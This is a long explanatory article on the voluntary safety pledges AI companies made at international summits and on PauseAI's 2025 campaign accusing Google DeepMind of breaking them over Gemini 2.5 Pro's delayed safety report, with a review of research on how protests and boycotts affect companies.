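# Activist campaigns that hold AI companies to their summit pledges

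## What did AI companies promise at the summits?

International AI summits bring together governments, technology companies and researchers to discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier developers, have made public promises about safety around these meetings. The promises are voluntary, so breaking one does not in itself expose a company to fines or lawsuits.

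Activists and watchdog groups have since accused particular companies of breaking these promises. The most visible case is the 2025 campaign by PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, against Google DeepMind over its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strength of such an accusation depends on what the company signed, and the summit texts are specific in some places and very vague in others.

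Each summit ended with a declaration signed by governments, but these declarations do not bind companies. The companies made their own commitments in separate, much shorter documents.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

At Bletchley, twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, ten countries, not including China, and the EU met to discuss testing with leaders from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, records that session.

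The statement uses soft language. The participants "recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to run safety tests, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outside bodies run them too, both before and after a model's release. No company agrees in the statement to hand a model to anyone by a given point.

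Britain itself took the concrete step of launching the AI Safety Institute, a government body whose first task was to have its tests ready for the models due out in 2024. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and UK AISI is the usual short form for both names. It is an external tester, a body outside the company that checks a model for dangerous abilities. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on companies to grant it pre-release access, the chance to test a model before the public can use it.

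Ministers described the outcome in stronger terms than the statement supports. A UK government press release (2023) from the same day said that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". Six months later, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported as fact that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before deployment. It added that three of the four had yet to do so, citing a Politico report from late April 2024. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) repeated the stronger account in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a review of the summits from the think tank Carnegie India, writing that countries and companies at Bletchley agreed to state-led testing before deployment.

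Companies may have given ministers firmer assurances in private, but the published statement contains none. Claims that companies promised pre-release access at Bletchley are based on press accounts and the government's own interpretation.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are different because the companies themselves make the promises. Britain and South Korea named sixteen signatories in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's press release of 21 May 2024. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The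 official record, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows one later change to the list, on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, which brought the number to twenty.

AGORA's archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is little more than a page or two long. It has a preamble followed by eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three "outcomes": companies manage the risks of their models, are accountable for doing so, and are suitably open about it.

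The only deadline is in the preamble. Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the February 2025 summit in France. A safety framework is a company's policy on which severe dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Companies give these policies different names. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Some signatories missed the deadline.

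Under Paragraph I, companies "will" assess the risks of their frontier models throughout a model's life, including before deployment (making the model available for use) and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

The sentence on outsiders is weaker. Companies "should" consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", and the examples of external evaluators are independent third parties, the company's home government and other bodies that government deems appropriate. The duty is to consider outside results. A company that commissions no outside test can cite the words "as appropriate" in its defence, although this would be harder if it never considered whether it needed one.

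A note at the end defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Google that is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. UK AISI therefore has no special claim under paragraph I on an American company's models. It can be involved as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government considers suitable.

The most dramatic promise builds on paragraphs II and III, which require each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain how it chose them. For example, a company might decide not to tolerate a model that gives real help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. It must then set out how it would keep the risk down, whether by changing the model's behaviour or by protecting its weights (the numerical values that make up a trained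 model) from theft.

In **Paragraph IV**, companies commit to have explicit processes for handling a model that reaches a threshold, and to go ahead only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, praised this promise in particular in the press release, and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

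Taken literally, paragraph IV is a strong commitment, but the company controls almost every part of it. The company sets the threshold, with input from governments and other "trusted actors" where appropriate, measures the model against it, and judges whether its own precautions are good enough. An outsider could show that a company had broken the commitment if the company's own published results put a model over its threshold and the company released it without adequate safeguards. It is hard to see how an outsider could prove a breach otherwise.

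**Paragraph VII** requires companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, except where publication would increase risk or would give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under this wording, commercial sensitivity alone does not justify withholding information. Companies should still share what they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

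Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and whether the companies follow those frameworks. A company could comply by writing that no outsider takes part, but it would have to write that. This makes the paragraph more useful to campaigners than the grander language elsewhere, because a member of the public can check whether a company has given an explanation.

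Under the preamble, companies' approaches to meeting the outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. When their approaches change, companies promise to be open about it and to give their reasons in public updates. A company may therefore loosen its safety framework without breaking the Seoul commitments, provided it announces and explains the change.

### What the Seoul text leaves open

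The copy in AGORA defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deployment". Companies often release a model first to a few trusted customers, then to anyone under a label such as "preview" or "experimental", and finally as a finished product. The risk assessment in paragraph I has to come before deployment, so it matters a great deal which stage counts. The natural reading is that a model is deployed once the general public can use it, whatever the label, since that is when strangers can start to misuse it. A company can reply that a trial release is part of the testing, and the wording doesn't rule this out, even if it fits poorly with the paragraph's purpose.

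The definition of frontier AI is also loose, covering highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company whose new model is slightly behind its rivals' best could argue that the commitments do not apply to that model.

A model card, which some companies call a system card, reports one model's abilities, limits and safety tests, whereas a safety framework is a general policy. The model card is usually the only place where the public can find out what tests the company ran before release. The closest commitment in the Seoul text is in the preamble's list of best practices, where companies affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The text does not use the phrase "model card" or set a date for this reporting. A company that publishes its model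 card weeks after release has therefore broken no explicit Seoul deadline, and a critic has to argue from paragraph VII and the overall purpose of the commitments that the delay defeats the promise.

Paragraph VI commits companies to internal accountability, with assigned roles and resources, but no body receives complaints, rules on them or imposes penalties. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over pre-deployment access, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

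Supporters of the deal did expect outsiders to use it. In the press release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, predicted that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time, described the commitments as more real than almost any other kind, but said that people paid almost no attention to what the existing safety plans contained or whether companies were following them.

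### The White House and G7 promises

Campaigners also cite two sets of promises made outside the summits in 2023. That July, leading American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a pledge to publish a report, with safety evaluations, for each significant new model they release. This pledge is more specific about publication than anything in the Seoul text. The G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed its code of conduct, also called the Hiroshima code, under Japan's presidency. The code is guidance for any organisation that develops advanced AI, whereas the Seoul text is a pledge by named companies.

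Unlike the Seoul pledges, the G7 code has a regular form for companies to fill in. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*, reporting started in February 2025, and nineteen companies had their first answers published that April. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes the form as a voluntary tool for monitoring how organisations apply the code. Companies report on themselves in a survey that takes three to four hours.

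### New Delhi, February 2026, and after

By the New Delhi summit, the focus had shifted away from AI safety. Singh and colleagues counted fifteen references to "AI safety" in the government declaration from Bletchley, fourteen in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's, which did not contain the word "safety" at all. Word counts are a crude measure, but the company promises also shifted away from safety.

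Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, named eleven of them. Seven of those had also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, are Indian.

They promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can follow the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings, especially those underrepresented in existing tests. The Asia Group expected companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima form.

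Neither promise covers danger thresholds, pre-release testing or holding back a model. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group on AI risk, said that risks ranging from child safety to loss of control came up in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but were left out of the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was more forgiving. He called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

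No later summit appears to have renewed the Seoul text. Four more companies signed it just before the Paris summit, which was also the deadline for the frameworks. But the statement governments issued in Paris dealt mainly with sustainability, human rights and inclusion, and the United States and Britain declined to sign that statement. The Seoul text has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, however, and after Paris the Montreal AI Ethics Institute considered the commitments still in place for the twenty signatories, while the future of such standards was an open question.

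The next chance to renew the pledges is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reported that Swiss members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups have asked their government to focus the summit on extreme risks and aim for verifiable results. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants a joint declaration and as little regulation as possible. He told an industry gathering in Bern that companies should set the standards for trustworthy AI themselves, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026).

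## Why campaign on a promise the company has already made?

PauseAI, which began in 2023 as a volunteer movement, wants much more than safety reports. Its long-term aim is a halt to frontier AI development until developers can ensure that more powerful systems will be safe. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, let a company keep building as long as it stays within thresholds it sets for itself.

### From a moratorium to a safety report

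PauseAI asked for the moratorium directly at its first demonstrations outside Google DeepMind. In May 2023 its organisers called for a worldwide halt to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and planned a gathering of up to thirty people outside DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London. *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, a 2025 local newspaper report by Foot, described the first King's Cross protest as a "two-man demo".

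The group took the same demand to governments. In June 2023 PauseAI (2023) urged Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to take the lead on a pause. *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) reported that the group called for a "global moratorium" that October, shortly before the Bletchley summit. When officials from several countries met in San Francisco in November 2024, PauseAI asked the British government to come back with a treaty.

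Protesters at Google DeepMind in June 2025 made a far smaller demand, "Stick to your commitments". PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes the request as simple, "just that Google honour the promises they've already made". The organisers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its future safety reports, and state for each release which government agencies and independent groups had tested the model, and when. The moratorium remained their ultimate goal.

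These requests go further than the slogan suggests. Google could follow the exact wording of the Seoul text without agreeing to a definition of deployment or a timetable. The request about outside testers has a firmer basis in paragraph VIII, on the role of outsiders. On the sign-up page for the protest, PauseAI also asked Google to "conduct proper external testing" before releasing models, which the Seoul text does not strictly require. In the version on its own website, PauseAI asks only for timely and transparent reports on the testing.

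In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI says it wants to hold Google to its word to maintain the legitimacy of the international summits and to make future regulation easier to pass. If a company can sign a pledge at a summit and then ignore it without anyone complaining, people have little reason to trust its next one. PauseAI accepts that today's models are not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argues that companies that ignore their promises while the risks are low are unlikely to keep them when the risks are high.

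PauseAI does not explain how the campaign would lead to regulation, and it could make regulation more or less likely. If Google complied, lawmakers would have a working practice to write into law. If it refused, campaigners would have evidence that voluntary promises fail. But compliance would also give ministers a reason not to regulate, and PauseAI, which wants a moratorium, would then have helped a much weaker system of voluntary pledges succeed.

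PauseAI kept its larger demand for a pause. In February 2026 more than 300 people marched through London to ask the heads of AI companies to support one publicly, according to PauseAI (2026), which organised the march with other groups. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that PauseAI Global's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the marchers they had come with different concerns, including safety, labour and art, but had all concluded that AI should slow down. A campaign about a broken promise needs even less agreement, because someone who finds talk of human extinction far-fetched can still object when Google breaks a promise.

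### Accountability politics

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named this tactic "accountability politics" in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), their study of networks that campaign across national borders on causes such as human rights and the environment. The term refers to the effort to hold powerful actors to principles or policies they have publicly endorsed. Keck and Sikkink's best-known example is the 1975 Helsinki Accords. The Soviet Union signed the accords, including their human rights provisions, and campaigners at home and abroad then cited those provisions against it.

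A company can't easily call a standard unreasonable after agreeing to it in public. Campaigners also have less to prove when they only need to compare what the company signed with what it did. To win support for a moratorium, PauseAI has to persuade people that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that a worldwide halt is feasible. The drawback is that campaigners can only hold the company to the wording it signed, including qualifiers such as "as appropriate".

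Keck and Sikkink wrote mainly about pressure on governments and international organisations. Companies don't face elections, so damage to their reputation has to affect them in other ways.

### How shame might reach a company

The press matters most because most other people learn about the accusation through it. A broken promise suits reporters because they can compare a document with a release date and ask the company to explain. They cannot check a forecast about superintelligence this way.

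Customers could then take their business elsewhere, although this is probably a weak threat. McDonnell and King (2013) noted in *Keeping up Appearances* that consumers are slow to change habits even when they support a boycott's ideals. Businesses that build products on a developer's models may care more about safety testing, but switching suppliers takes time and money.

Investors might sell their shares if they see the accusation of a broken pledge as a sign of bad management or trouble to come. This directly affects only publicly traded companies, although a damaged reputation could also make it harder for private developers to raise money.

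A company's own staff are an easily overlooked audience for these campaigns. AI researchers are hard to replace, and some chose their employer partly because of its promises about safety. If those promises turn out to be empty, researchers can complain internally, speak to reporters or leave. PauseAI's organisers had staff in mind from the start, and in 2023 they considered handing leaflets to DeepMind employees outside the office.

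Ministers who host a summit and praise its pledges look foolish when a company ignores its pledge, so they have a reason to press the company or legislate. Some evidence suggests that politicians distance themselves from companies that activists target. According to Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses*, a summary of research on boycotts in the United States, politicians returned a larger share of a company's campaign contributions after activists called a boycott against it.

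When campaigners accuse a company of breaking a pledge, its rivals can advertise their own better conduct, or quietly improve their conduct to avoid being accused next. McDonnell and King cite earlier work showing that a crisis at one prominent company often spreads to others in its industry. But if every developer publishes late, none looks bad by comparison.

### What research on protests and boycotts found

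Most of the relevant research concerns large American companies in the decades before social media, and much of it is about boycotts. PauseAI's 2025 demand did not include a boycott of Google's products. The findings are therefore a rough guide to AI campaigns, and they are strongest on the role of the press.

Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied 342 protests against publicly traded companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. On average, the companies' shares did about 1 per cent worse than expected from twenty days before the protest to five days after it. King and Soule based the expected performance on how each company's shares had moved with the market over a 239-day period before the protest. When they left out 68 protests that coincided with other company news, such as earnings announcements or layoffs, the average shortfall shrank to 0.4 per cent, only just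 distinguishable from chance.

They also found that the size of the protest, the number of sponsoring groups and an accompanying boycott made no detectable difference, but each extra paragraph in the *New York Times* went with a further fall of about a tenth of a percentage point. King told BYU News that the best weapon of the "little guy" is "the media giving the story a lot of space".

Returns were about 4 percentage points lower for protests about labour issues than for protests about other matters, and about 5.5 points lower for protests about consumer issues. Companies that the newspaper had covered heavily over the previous year suffered less, which King and Soule attributed to investors already knowing those companies' faults. Their study did not test whether any company changed its behaviour.

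*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts of large public companies that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies, 53, or more than a third, conceded to the boycotters' demands, according to a business school summary in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. The rate for boycotts in general is probably lower, because the sample leaves out those that no national newspaper reported.

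Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy press attention and when their sales or reputation were already declining. Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers* quotes King's argument that boycotters get their influence from the damage their public claims do to a company's image. A company already struggling to protect its reputation has more reason to end the dispute quickly.

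In a later study, King found that a company's share price fell for each day that national newspapers covered a boycott. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives the daily fall as 0.7 per cent in one place and "nearly 1 percent" in another. King has also wondered whether boycotts are becoming less effective. In 2017, when activists on both the left and right were calling boycotts, he told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that companies might do better to "wait it out" until the news coverage passed.

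Companies can also respond to bad publicity without conceding anything. McDonnell and King compared 221 boycotted companies with 221 others that were similar in size, reputation and the number of "prosocial" press releases they had issued. These releases advertise good works such as disaster relief or support for education. The boycotted companies issued an average of 3.4 of them in the six months after a boycott began, up from 2.4 in the six months before, while the number at the comparison companies fell slightly.

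Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12 per cent increase in the rate at which the company issued press releases promoting its good works. None of the new releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King also found no significant change in how much money the releases promised to good causes.

An AI developer could answer a complaint about missing test results with a series of posts about its commitment to safety. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) separates concrete concessions from symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures. Publishing a testing timetable and keeping to it would be a concrete concession by Google, whereas a general statement about responsibility would be a symbolic gesture. PauseAI's demand for publication has an advantage. A press release does not reduce a factory's pollution, but publishing a full safety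 report would give the campaigners most of what they want.

Small responses can also lead to larger ones. King and his co-authors tracked whether 300 large American companies set up board committees on social responsibility or began publishing reports on it between 1993 and 2009. Kellogg Insight, a research magazine from Northwestern's business school, reported that the companies activists targeted most often were the most likely to take first steps that led to wider reforms.

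### When shaming should work

Put together, the theory and the research suggest that shaming has a better chance under these conditions, some of which an AI developer meets more easily than others:

- The promise is clear enough for an outsider to spot a breach. The Seoul commitments meet this condition only in part, most clearly in paragraph VIII.

- The national press gives the story space. The big AI companies are constantly in the news, so a campaign against one of them has a fair chance of a hearing. The same familiarity may protect a company like Google, since investors who read about it every day learn little from one more complaint.

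- The complaint matters to people the company depends on. This is a weak point for PauseAI. Its main worry is about future systems, and an ordinary user of Gemini loses nothing visible when a safety report arrives late. Staff and business customers are more promising audiences.

- The accusation contradicts the image the company sells. McDonnell and King give the example of Heinz, whose tuna brand had a wholesome, family-friendly image until campaigners accused it of needlessly killing dolphins. AI developers that present themselves as careful and responsible are vulnerable in the same way.

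- The company is already losing sales or standing. PauseAI itself described Gemini 2.5 Pro as arguably the most capable model that any company had released, so it was hardly catching Google at a weak moment.

- Giving in is cheaper than holding out. None of these studies measured the cost of a concession, but it is probably the best argument for asking for a safety report before asking for a moratorium. Publishing the results of tests that a company has already run costs very little compared with halting development. It becomes more expensive if the results are embarrassing, or if the company never ran the tests.

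## What did PauseAI accuse Google DeepMind of, and what did Google reply?

PauseAI accuses Google of letting the public use its most capable AI model for weeks before publishing any safety results, and of refusing to tell reporters whether any government had tested it. Google denies breaking its commitments. The two sides largely agree on the dates, which news reports and Google's own documents mostly confirm.

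### The first five weeks

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Developers could try it immediately in Google AI Studio, the company's website for experimenting with its models, and subscribers could use it in Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the Gemini chatbot. Google published no information about safety tests.

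On 29 March Google opened the model to all Gemini users, including those who paid nothing. Google said on X that it wanted to get its most intelligent model into "more people's hands asap" (Android Authority, 2025). TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. PauseAI's timeline says anyone could use the model for free from 25 March, which seems to be four days too early, but this makes little difference to the complaint.

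Reporters soon asked where the model card was. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model card was not out yet because the model was an "experimental" release. According to TIME, she said that Google makes such releases in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model and then publishes a model card when the finished product launches. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

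By then the release was hardly limited, since Google had opened the model to free users five days earlier. Doshi's explanation is also incomplete, because a company can publish the results it already has even if it might reasonably want to wait for final numbers on a model it is still changing.

A week after first promising a report, Google still hadn't published one. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that Google had also not answered when they asked whether it had submitted the model to UK AISI or its American equivalent, the US AI Safety Institute. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to test, so the answer might easily have been yes. Nolan and Kahn suggested that the refusal to answer might itself violate paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to explain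 how outsiders take part. PauseAI later based its main accusation on this exchange.

### The short card and the long one

Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. The card called the model "Preview" instead of "Experimental", but Google explained in a footnote added in May that this meant the March experimental version. Google therefore published the card before the product was finished, which makes Doshi's explanation for the delay harder to accept.

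Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had seven numbered pages, and much of it covered how Google had trained the model and how the model scored against rivals. In the safety section, Google listed the kinds of test it had run, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations under its safety framework. The closest thing to an independent check was a set of "assurance evaluations" by people who were outside the model's development team but apparently still worked for Google.

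The only safety scores came from five automated tests, which compared the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. In text conversations, for example, the new model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often. Google named the main safety limitations as "over-refusals and tone", meaning the model turned down some harmless requests and could sound preachy. Google gave no results on whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and it mentioned no outside testers. It said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

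Google rejected the criticism the next day. In Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), a spokesperson called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Google also said it would publish a fuller technical report when it released the final version, and would publish such reports "once per model family".

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before it released the model, and perhaps still hadn't, or that it might now be withholding results until full release. Google said in the card that the technical report would come after the model became generally available, which gives some support to the second explanation. Bankston also worried that one report per model family might leave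 out later versions adapted for purposes such as coding, which can behave very differently.

On 28 April Google replaced the short card with a much longer one, which TIME put at seventeen pages. This version did include tests for dangerous capabilities. Google's safety framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated again on 9 May, Google concluded that the model had reached none of these levels.

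The model had, however, reached one of the early-warning thresholds that Google sets well below the critical levels. This one concerned whether the model could significantly help with serious cyberattacks, cutting their cost to a tenth or less. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy problems, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google wrote that a model might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future", and that it was preparing to test more often and speed up its protections.

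The short card therefore left out what was probably the most important safety finding. For the first month, people outside Google could not learn that a model open to hundreds of millions of users had triggered one of the company's own safety alerts.

It is also unclear when Google ran these tests. The April card listed the safety framework evaluations among activities that took place "prior to release", and the May version omits that phrase. Google may simply have tidied the text, but it also wrote in May that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. A company could rely on that reasoning to release a new model before finishing the new tests. Neither card has dates that would settle this, and Google's statements to reporters were too general to help.

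The longer card was the first to mention outside testers. Google wrote that it tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks both internally and through "third party external testers". It reported its internal results, but didn't name the external testers or publish what they found. Google's own experts asked the model open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not chemical ones, which the external testers did cover.

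Further technical reports followed up to June. According to PauseAI, none of them named the testers or stated whether a government was among them.

### The accusation

PauseAI set out its case most carefully in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper that accompanied its later letter to Google. The group argues that Google broke the "spirit" of paragraph I, on risk assessment before deployment, because the first safety report came out almost a month after the public could use the model and didn't mention external testing. It also argues that Google "explicitly" broke paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments took part, even when reporters asked.

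The distinction between "spirit" and "explicitly" is sensible, because a late report doesn't show that Google skipped the risk assessment, and PauseAI doesn't claim in the paper that it did. PauseAI has better evidence under paragraph VIII, because the Fortune reporters asked Google the question and reported getting no answer.

PauseAI was less careful when it advertised its protest. An early version of its sign-up page said Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". PauseAI later changed the sentence to follow the weaker wording of the Seoul text, but it kept the line "No external evaluation" in its account of what safety experts found when they looked for a report in March. That line fairly describes what Google had published, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that no outsider ever tested the model.

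PauseAI also argued that Google had broken its White House and Hiroshima promises, "at least in spirit". These promises were side issues in the campaign, and the group based none of its formal demands on them.

### The demonstration of 30 June

PauseAI supporters took the complaint to King's Cross in London on Monday 30 June 2025. They met in Granary Square and held a mock trial of Google outside the Google DeepMind offices in Handyside Street, with speeches and chants. *Activists Question Google's Commitment to AI Oversight Following Gemini 2.5 Pro Release* (2025), a blog post, reports that the trial also had a gavel and a jury. The format was apt because nobody has the job of hearing complaints under the Seoul commitments.

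The host was Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, who had taken part in the group's two-man protest in 2023. Ella Hughes, who organised the demonstration, told the Islington Tribune that Google needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention", even if politicians were letting things slide (Loubser, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, 4 July).

Other protesters raised concerns well beyond the late report. Louis Bergman, who lobbies Congress on AI and had flown in from Philadelphia, predicted that AI would kill everyone unless governments stepped in soon. He wanted AI companies to be regulated as heavily as "a meat packer or a hairdresser". Tom Bibby, who handles PauseAI's communications, thought it incredibly likely that everyone would die if anyone built an AI they could not control. Hughes spoke about law graduates in Germany who were struggling to find work.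 Loubser spent only a few lines on Google's broken promises.

Attendance figures for the protest differ by a factor of two or more. PauseAI announced beforehand that it would be the group's biggest protest yet, with more than 100 people. Its sign-up page showed 100 people going shortly before the event, and PauseAI's page now lists 129 as having attended. That number probably counts registrations, since event pages like this do not usually record who turned up.

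Business Insider put the crowd at about 60, and a blog post summarising its coverage said "over 5 dozen". Eight months later, when a much larger march passed the same offices, Transformer wrote that the 2025 protest had drawn "just a few dozen people". Business Insider's figure is the best because it is the only one from an outside reporter who was there. It suggests that roughly half of those who signed up came. By that count, the protest could still have been PauseAI's biggest at the time.

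Google made no comment to Business Insider, but a spokesperson said in a statement to the Islington Tribune that the company was committed to developing AI safely and that "we continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changes. The spokesperson didn't mention Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Seoul commitments or outside testers.

The word "evolve" echoes the Seoul preamble. The preamble asks companies to explain such changes, but Google did not tell the Tribune what it had changed or why.

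### The letter of 29 August

Two months later, PauseAI UK made the same complaint through politicians. It published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, which it had shared exclusively with TIME beforehand. PauseAI's volunteers had gathered signatures by emailing their members of parliament, an inexpensive method that small groups can manage.

TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, both reported 60 signatories. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, from more than ten political parties, along with four civil society organisations. Three more people may have signed after the letter went to the press. The 63 names break down as follows:

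| Where they sit | Signatories |
|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 |
| House of Lords, including two bishops | 22 |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 |
| Welsh Parliament | 7 |

"Sixty parliamentarians" is accurate but might suggest 60 MPs. Only 14 of the 650 members of the House of Commons signed. Another 27 signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have much less power over a technology company than Westminster does. The political range is more impressive than the number, since the MPs include Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, and Carla Denyer, a Green.

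Among the peers, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI" if leading companies treat their commitments as optional. Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, said it was important to know the timeline and who the testers were. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that releases a vehicle and asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. He also asked how much of Google's investment went into public safety and how much into computing power.

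Besides the late report, the letter has a paragraph on the danger of human extinction, which cites the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as putting the chance at 10 per cent or more. The politicians who signed the letter therefore also put their names to some of PauseAI's larger worries, although none of the demands depends on those worries.

PauseAI UK repeated, word for word, its three demands from the June protest: a definition of deployment, a timetable for safety reports, and named testers with testing dates. The definition would rule out Doshi's explanation, because labelling a model "experimental" could not postpone its safety report. The timetable demand lets Google choose the interval, so a company could meet it by announcing a two-month delay for every model, which is not what PauseAI intends. The testing dates matter because a test that starts after launch can't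 warn anyone beforehand. Paragraph VIII mentions neither names nor dates.

The letter is a little unfair to Google in one respect. PauseAI UK wrote that "only a minimal 'model card'" appeared a month after the launch, without any substantive detail about external evaluations. That describes the card of 16 April well, but it omits the longer version of 28 April, which came out closer to a month after the launch and included dangerous-capability results. The criticism about external evaluations still holds, because the longer version contained almost nothing about them.

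PauseAI UK also called Google "among the first" to abandon the Seoul standards. TIME pointed out that OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool that February and published the safety report 22 days later, as long as Google took to publish its first card. Miller told TIME that PauseAI was also worried about other companies' apparent violations but had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

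### Google's denial and what it disclosed

This time Google answered the accusation directly, with a spokesperson telling TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments." The spokesperson added that the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google gave the same defence to Fortune, where Nolan reported that the company stood by its testing and reporting.

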